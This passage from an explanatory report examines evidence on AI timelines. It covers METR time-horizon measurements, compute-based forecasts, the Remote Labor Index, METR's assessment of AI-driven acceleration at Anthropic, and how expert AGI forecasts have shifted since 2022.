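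Time horizons are also harder to measure on long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval around one model's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. In March, METR (2026) noted that its results were growing more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May the time horizon had begun to saturate, as other benchmarks do, and METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

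METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. Longer tasks are laborious to add because timing five people on a single month-long task takes more than 800 hours of skilled work.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This is expected because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. The doubling time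 could still be wrong if the error grows with task length, for example if METR happened to hire stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

### How long until month-long tasks?

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long AGI timelines once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. A working month, about 167 hours, is a reasonable approximation of that length.

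In May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours. The number of doublings from there to a working month is

log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) = 5.75

At the recent pace of roughly one doubling every four months, this would take 23 months, until April 2028. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, based on data going back to 2019, it would take 40 months, until September 2029.

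The November update gives a later starting point. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That week is more likely to be a 50% horizon than an 80% horizon, which would leave only about two doublings to go. To grow from 3.1 hours in May to 40 hours in November, the 80% horizon would have had to double every 1.7 months, twice the reported pace. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the example above, it is now about 8 hours.

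| Starting 80% horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At one every 4 months | At one every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 (if the week is an 80% horizon) | 2.1 | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| 8 hours, November 2026 (if the week is a 50% horizon) | 4.4 | May 2028 | June 2029 |

Under the more likely interpretation, the newer figure hardly changes the date, because AI has improved about as fast as the four-month trend implied. The choice of doubling time affects the date more than errors in the starting point do. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter, the date would be about five months later at the faster pace, whereas switching between the two doubling times changes it by more than a year.

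The calculation also assumes that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR did not rely on an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. For the same reason, the data cannot rule out a slowdown. Early in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once training on problems with checkable answers used a sizeable share of developers' computing power and could no longer grow so quickly. The 3.6-month doubling in November suggests that this slowdown has not started.

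An AI that could complete month-long software tasks would not count as AGI under any definition in use, and it might not even be able to replace programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo first thought this required an 80% horizon of three years, then reduced it to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. So even if forecasters could measure the trend perfectly, they would still have to guess how long the horizon needs to be.

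### Forecasts from computing power

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (Cotra, 2020) tries to derive the end point from biology. It estimates how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The report uses several comparisons with living things. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second and takes about 10^9 seconds (some 30 years) to learn what an adult knows. That comes to 10^24 operations, before allowing for machines learning less efficiently than children. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the animal brains in our evolutionary history performed about 10^41 operations. Estimates for training a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain fell between these two figures.

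Cotra gave each comparison a weight, then projected how much computing a developer could afford in each future year, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was the weighted share of the computing estimates that a developer could afford to meet by then. The median was around 2050.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that how much computing the brain uses is a poor guide to how much AI will need, because evolution and engineers arrive at very different designs. The objection is especially serious for the lowest and highest comparisons. Training GPT-4 probably took about twenty times the lowest figure of 10^24 operations, yet GPT-4 was not transformative. The highest figure is based on rerunning evolution, which nobody intends to do.

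Projecting what developers can afford mattered at least as much as the biology. The lowest and highest biological estimates differ by a factor of 10^17. If effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, as it recently has, developers would cross that range in about 16 years. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, it would have taken several decades. This is why Cotra's underestimate of progress in algorithms, which Alexander identified as the forecast's main fault, made the forecast so much less accurate. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because of a lower bar for what counted as transformative.

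The method did get forecasters to state their assumptions as numbers, which let others find the wrong one. Its other lasting contribution is the idea that progress depends on computing power rather than on time. If investment in chips stalled, a forecast of this kind would predict a slowdown, but extending the trend on METR's chart would not.

### From test tasks to paid work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and mostly have results that a computer can mark. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to real work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The AI system receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would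 accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best agent scored 2.5%. Project length can explain only part of this shortfall. Half of the projects had taken freelancers more than about 11 hours, and METR's curve, with the steepness used in the example above, gives a system with GPT-5's horizon about a 20% chance at an 11-hour task. The kind of work presumably explains the rest. Agents delivered files that would not open, left out parts of the job or produced poor work.

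Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The odds of an acceptable result had grown about 27-fold in 13 months. If they kept growing at that rate, the score would pass 90% around September 2027. That projection rests on only two data points, and the remaining projects may be harder in some new way. Still, the result weakens the argument, made in 2025, that progress on tests was not carrying over to paid work.

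The index leaves out team coordination and work that involves dealing with clients throughout, such as tutoring. A system can also do well on projects designed for outsiders without being much use as a colleague. Epoch tested six models on work that its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

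Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the popular charts are badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, where the 80% horizon on real research work is roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam sets these against a horizon of 26.7 hours in September, which makes the charts look wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. But the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from ECI scores, not a METR measurement, and it looks too high beside the roughly 8 hours that the November figures suggest. Still, even METR's measured 3.1 hours from May is about 15 times OpenAI's figure.

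Some of that remaining gap may come from the 80% threshold rather than from task length. Suppose a fifth of employees' requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, perhaps because the instructions are vague or the system lacks access to a file. The 80% horizon is then close to zero, even if the system completes every other request, including week-long tasks. Naam's comparison is good evidence that office work is messier than benchmarks, but weak evidence about how long a task AI can handle when the request is clear.

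METR's own studies also found that AI systems did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged whether the work was usable as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth measuring is a large part of research, so these failures are relevant to an intelligence explosion as well as to AGI.

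### Abilities that these instruments leave out

None of these measures tests whether a system gets better at a job over months. Agents start each task afresh in both METR's tests and the Remote Labor Index. A proper test would put a system in one job for half a year and compare its work in the last month with its work in the first, but at the current pace its developer would have released a better model before the test ended. Researchers could run a shorter version over a few weeks, but it would miss whatever takes people months to learn.

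The tasks also exclude physical work, because they are all done on a computer. A rising ECI or time horizon is therefore at best indirect evidence about high-level machine intelligence or the Metaculus question, both of which include physical tasks.

METR's horizon covers even desk jobs unevenly, because it comes mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some occupation is a hundred times shorter than in software, it needs 6.6 doublings to reach today's software level. That would take a little over two years if it doubles every four months, as in software, or almost four years if it doubles every seven months.

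Definitions with a cost condition, such as LEAP's, also require a measure of cost. Neither an ECI score nor a time horizon includes a price, so a system could set a record on both and still be too expensive to meet the definition.

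## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at one leading company. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that most of the increase was due to AI. Good's intelligence explosion would also require the speed-up to keep growing as the models improved, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

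### The feedback loop

AI researchers think of ways to improve a model or its training, write code to try them, and run experiments to find out which ones work. This takes labour and computing power. The improvements that work produce a better AI system, which can then do some of the labour. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, breaks the loop into three stages. Better AI adds research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort leads to better AI. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on how much each stage increases the next.

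Suppose AI systems do all the research and the supply of computing power is fixed. Each time their software becomes twice as efficient, they can do four times as much work. But this only doubles the pace of research, because they have no additional computers to run experiments on. The outcome then depends on how fast ideas run out, measured by how much more efficient the software becomes each time the total research ever done doubles.

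| Gain in efficiency when total research doubles | Time for the first doubling of efficiency | Each later doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 6 months | Takes 11% less time than the last | 3.1 years |
| 2 times | 6 months | Takes the same time | 5 years |
| 1.7 times | 6 months | Takes 19% more time than the last | 12.3 years |

In the top row, the doublings speed up so much that the formula produces infinitely many of them in about four and a half years, though a real explosion would reach a physical limit first. In the bottom row, AI does all of its own research and still becomes a thousand times more efficient, but there is no explosion. So even proof that AI is helping to build better AI would not show which row describes our situation.

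### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to look for the effect in its internal records. The work ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. It did not try the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

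METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR team reached this conclusion.

The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

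When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gains and make 1.9 too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is presumably too low. Outsiders can't tell from the published data which explanation is right.

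Most of the evidence that persuaded METR is not public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said that this material could help other developers speed up.

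Anthropic's earlier public statements understated how much AI was speeding up its research, although a company preparing to sell shares, as it was, might want to look fast. In an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The claim was less certain in the private version of that document, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This makes hype an unlikely explanation for the result, but the hidden evidence is still just as hard to check.

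### A jump or a steeper trend?

A feedback loop should make the trend steeper, whereas a single large improvement, such as a much bigger model, would raise the scores once and leave the slope unchanged. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone fit a one-time jump fairly well, with the jump coming when the first Claude Mythos model appeared. The unreleased models that METR added don't fit that pattern, because their scores kept climbing quickly afterward. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong reader dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with both changes and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well. So some of the apparent doubling may be a jump that won't repeat, but probably not all of it.

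A steeper trend can also have causes other than AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had already begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time human researchers turned to reasoning training. A second Epoch AI analysis found the acceleration in three of four measures. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's doubling comes on top of the earlier acceleration. That earlier acceleration also means that progress can nearly double in speed without any feedback loop, because researchers found a method that worked.

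METR therefore had to judge what caused the latest change. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

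METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff described "signs of life". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports METR's caveat that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Much of the remaining human work is deciding which experiments are worth running, which is hard to grade.

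### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The calculation divides progress between growth in computing power and better algorithms. If the pace doubled while computing power kept growing at the same rate, algorithms must account for the whole increase. At the rates given earlier, computing power grew fourfold a year and algorithms improved threefold, so effective computing power grew twelvefold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means 144-fold growth a year. Computing power still supplies a factor of 4, so algorithms must supply 36, which is 3.3 times their old pace on the same scale. Cotra's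 own assumptions give 2.5 to 3, and she widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that points on Anthropic's index track effective computing power, which nobody has shown for the newest models.

Next, Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally in the search for better algorithms, so that

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

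If computing power hasn't grown any faster, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as quickly takes 4 to 9 times the labour. This assumes that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, a relationship chosen for convenience rather than measured. If the exponent on labour were two thirds instead of one half, tripling the pace would take only 5.2 times the labour, and if it were one third, tripling the pace would take 27 times.

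The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the same amount of help achieves less after a few months. Cotra guesses that the speed-up in labour must now be about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. By tenfold she means as if each researcher lived through ten days in every calendar day. That would help more than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people get in one another's way.

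The squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the starting estimate. The table assumes that algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and leaves out the allowance for harder ideas.

| Overall pace due to AI, relative to before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Speed-up in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
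| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore allows almost anything from a good set of tools to a transformed profession.

Other evidence on labour points mostly to the smaller speed-ups near the top of the table, though much of it is older. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, ran the figure through several economic models. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a fourfold speed-up in all activities, including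 meetings and thinking, very unlikely.

Cotra points out that Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to her estimate, but the figure comes from informal emoji polls, to which METR gave little weight. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) has since found that newer tools do speed developers up. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents put the typical gain in speed at 3 times but the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, presumably because AI makes it easy to do low-value work.

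A three- to sixfold speed-up seems easier to reconcile with this evidence than a tenfold one, though it would still be extraordinary. Anthropic's unreleased models are better than any the surveys covered.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has built a simulation of the whole loop in which AI speeds up its own development. The group became known for AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research.

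In the model, AI first takes over more and more of the coding, so researchers can run more experiments, up to the limit set by computing power. AI also gets better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste, so researchers learn more from each one. Their findings make the software more efficient, with diminishing returns, and this leads to better AI at the next step. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the forecasters give each a range of plausible values, run the simulation many times with different values, and count how often each outcome occurs.

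In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's two main figures that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.) In the forecasts they had published from the model less than three months earlier, even the boldest version, which used Kokotajlo's values, gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. The group now estimated that reality was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

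The forecasters then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulation runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
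| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of it happening before 2029 was previously 50%. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

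The dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of them extend recent trends at the same company. The February date also depends on METR's figure being right and comes from a small, unusual set of runs. The observation those runs match had less than a 4% chance under the model. A likely explanation is that the model is wrong, in which case the runs may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

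The observation is also uncertain. Suppose a forecaster really believed there was a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more, and that METR would announce a rough doubling 70% of the time if the speed-up were that large and 10% if it were smaller. By Bayes' rule, the announcement should raise the forecaster's 4% to about 23%. Someone who goes from 4% to near certainty must either have great trust in METR's unpublished evidence or never have believed the 4%. The second is quite possible, because forecasters often don't fully trust their own models.

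Mowshowitz hardly changed his forecast because he had already expected something like this. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who revises their forecast a lot now is probably right to, but must have made a mistake before.

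### Limits on computing power

METR's assessment is more informative about when AI will automate AI research than about what will happen afterwards. Davidson revised his view strongly toward early automation but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion, which he thinks "could go either way".

He did become more confident in the first stage of the loop, because a moderate improvement in AI seems to have added a great deal of research labour. He changed his mind less about whether labour can keep speeding up research without a matching increase in computing power. Some economists hold that whichever input grows more slowly limits how fast research can go. METR's finding counts against the strictest version of this view, under which extra labour would have achieved almost nothing at Anthropic. But a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

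Today's data can't settle this, as two simple assumptions show. One is Cotra's square root, under which more labour always helps. The other is that before AI helped, researchers spent a quarter of a typical project waiting for experiments to finish, and that extra labour can't shorten that wait.

| Speed-up in labour | Speed-up in research, square-root rule | Speed-up in research, fixed waiting time |
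|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.1 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.0 times |

Cotra estimates that Anthropic now has a tenfold speed-up in labour. At that level the two cases are almost indistinguishable, but at larger speed-ups they differ greatly. If waiting time is fixed, research never goes more than four times as fast as before. Assuming that algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, AI as a whole would improve at most 2.5 times as fast as before. Davidson likewise expects full automation to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast even if there is no runaway feedback.

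Researchers can shorten the waiting time by using better judgment to skip experiments they would learn little from, and by testing some ideas on small models that train quickly. But other ideas help only in very large models, and nobody can discover those without paying for large training runs.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important evidence against an early limit on acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the details, and one year is short compared with the timescales in the table.

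Ege Erdil is the best-known forecaster who gives such limits a lot of weight. In essays for Epoch AI in 2025, he argued that research effort and computing power for experiments are complements, so a large increase in one achieves little without the other. He also doubted that AI could automate research long before it could automate most other work, because research requires many ordinary skills. In the November 2026 debate hosted by Patel, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

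METR's assessment counts against at least the strong form of the first argument, but Erdil's forecast allows for major advances soon. He gave a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, and he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Their forecasts differ enough that one should prove much less accurate than the other by the end of that year.

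### Does the economy show any acceleration?

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel partly agrees. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive than they could be because they can't learn on the job. But he thinks AI research could speed up before most other work does. If so, the start of an intelligence explosion might not be visible in the wider economy, though its later stages should be.

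In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus reasoned that the answer depends on whether cheap computing can replace other inputs or only complement them. If it can replace them, businesses will use more of it as the price falls, computing will make up a growing share of the economy, and growth will accelerate. If it can't, the economy will still need people and materials, which improve slowly and will hold growth back. This applies the earlier argument about waiting for experiments to the whole economy.

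Nordhaus proposed tests for whether a singularity is approaching. For example, productivity growth should accelerate, and a rising share of income should go to owners of capital rather than workers. In the United States, capital's share had been rising, but productivity growth had not been accelerating. He concluded that a singularity was not near. His data ended before ChatGPT, so they don't cover the effects of generative AI.

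Output per hour worked would be a better measure than total output for anyone repeating the tests today, because building data centres and filling them with chips would raise total output for a while even if the chips turned out to be useless.

AI companies' revenue growth has accelerated. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. However, Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10-fold a year throughout, and OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold. Combined growth accelerates even when neither company's growth does, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. For example, if a company with 90% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and its rival grows 10-fold,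 the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

Revenue also affects the loop because companies can spend it on computing power. That would let them run more experiments, but only as fast as suppliers can build the chips and power stations.

If Altman is right that the singularity has already arrived, and he means something that would affect the economy, productivity should clearly be growing faster by now. Ordinary productivity growth would be good evidence against his claim, but much weaker evidence about what will happen in the next few years. Anthropic's acceleration began only in late 2025, most businesses can't use its best models, and a company that gets a better model still has to reorganise its work before it produces more. Productivity figures for 2026 would therefore probably look much the same whether or not a feedback loop had started inside the laboratories.

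## How far have forecasts moved since 2022?

Most groups of forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022, though by widely varying amounts. AI researchers moved their median forecast 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Volunteers on Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away in 2020, and their median is now 2030. Several well-known individuals' forecasts have changed direction twice since 2023.

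### The record

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reprints the oldest survey in the table below, in which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The three surveys by Grace and colleagues use the harder standard of HLMI. In between, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked about machines that can do all or almost all tasks that people can do.

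| Forecast | When | Who answered | Milestone | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 people in four groups | Most human professions | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 AI researchers | HLMI | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Late 2019 | AI researchers, including some from the 2016 survey | Every or almost every task | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | Summer 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2060 |
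| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| Metaculus | 2020 | Volunteers | Turing test, exams, programming, model car | About 2070 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Volunteers | The same | 2033 |
| Metaculus | Late 2026 | About 1,900 volunteers | The same | April 2030 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Experts | Desk jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | Desk jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |

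Both LEAP groups give an 80% chance that the condition in the last column will hold.

Müller and Bostrom asked about an easier milestone, and their overall median depended on whom they asked, so the 21-year gap between the first two rows does not mean that opinion moved back 21 years between 2013 and 2016. People from conferences on AGI gave a median of 2040 and supplied more answers than any other group. The median was 2048 for people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both members of the Greek AI association and the most-cited authors in the field.

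Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. The respondents' median date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Researchers new to the survey gave dates similar to those from 2016. So there was no sign of a trend toward earlier dates just before GPT-3 came out.

AI Impacts, the project behind the surveys by Grace and colleagues, asked researchers again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". At least one date moved later, however. According to Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, compared with 2050 in the 2023 survey. The answers also predate most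 of the progress in reasoning models and agents, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That result doesn't show how soon they expect AGI, since people can want a slowdown because they think AI is dangerous, whatever their timeline.

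### Every task or every job?

The 2023 survey's forecast dates for when AI could do every task (2047) and every job (2116) are 69 years apart. Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for tasks and 774 for jobs, but Grace and colleagues assigned them at random, so differences in expertise can't explain the gap. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Asking researchers for a year instead of a probability also changes the answer. In the raw responses that Adamczewski tabulated, researchers asked when HLMI would be 50% likely typically said in 20 years, while those asked how likely it was within 20 years typically said 30%.

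Forecasts about jobs also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a given chance of full automation typically said 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance. A straight line between those points gives about a 23% chance at 50 years. But researchers asked for the chance within 50 years typically said 10%.

Most of the respondents had presumably never worked out a probability for either event before the survey. They would have made up an answer on the spot, using whatever the question supplied, whether that was a list of years, a list of probabilities, or the thought of a surgeon at work.

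Someone who quotes 2047 as the view of AI researchers is using the date for automating tasks, which is earlier than the date for automating jobs. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes leaving the jobs question out of its headline date as a bias. Adamczewski finds that other writers have reported the task date far more widely than the job date. He combines the two questions and, for the median researcher, gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2047 date that people most often quote could reasonably have been 26 years later.

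Framing matters less for measuring change, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as before. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for automating every job moved from 2164 to 2116. Counting from 2023, that shortened the wait by about a third, from 141 years to 93. The 13-year change for tasks also shortened the wait by about a third, from 37 years to 24. Respondents seem to have reacted to the year's news in much the same way on both questions, despite the large difference between the dates they gave.

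### Individual forecasters

A group's median forecast can move because its membership has changed, even if nobody has revised a forecast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, avoids this problem in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) by following people who have published at least two forecasts. The chart covers thirteen individuals, along with Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. The milestone is the point when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

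Most of these forecasters moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project then moved to later dates during 2025, as did the Metaculus crowd, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier date that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast moved to an earlier date again.

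The chart is good evidence of which way forecasts have moved, but weak evidence of how far. FutureSearch admits that its definition only loosely fits what some of the forecasters were predicting. One may have been predicting when an AI will program better than any human, and another when an AI will be able to do nearly all remote work. The chart also rounds the date each forecast was made to one of four points in time, so a forecast from January 2026 can appear under late 2025.

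Forecasters may have had good reason to reverse direction twice in three years. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, and his own forecasts often landed halfway between the two. A forecaster with that uncertainty should predict a later date after a few disappointing months and an earlier one after a few good months. According to FutureSearch, rapid progress at Anthropic in early 2026 persuaded Kokotajlo and Lifland to move their dates earlier.

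Dwarkesh Patel made a larger change in November 2026, when AI's progress in mathematics helped persuade him to expect superintelligence by 2030. He now also expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

Six days after Patel's announcement, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts now say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Stories like this are a skewed sample of opinion, because an expert who admits to a serious mistake is more newsworthy than one who has given the same date since 2022.

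### How much of the movement did generative AI cause?

GPT-3 came out in 2020, between the first and second surveys by Grace and colleagues, but researchers' median forecast moved by only one year. Image generators were already attracting attention when the second survey ran in the summer of 2022. On Metaculus, forecasters in 2020 put AGI half a century away.

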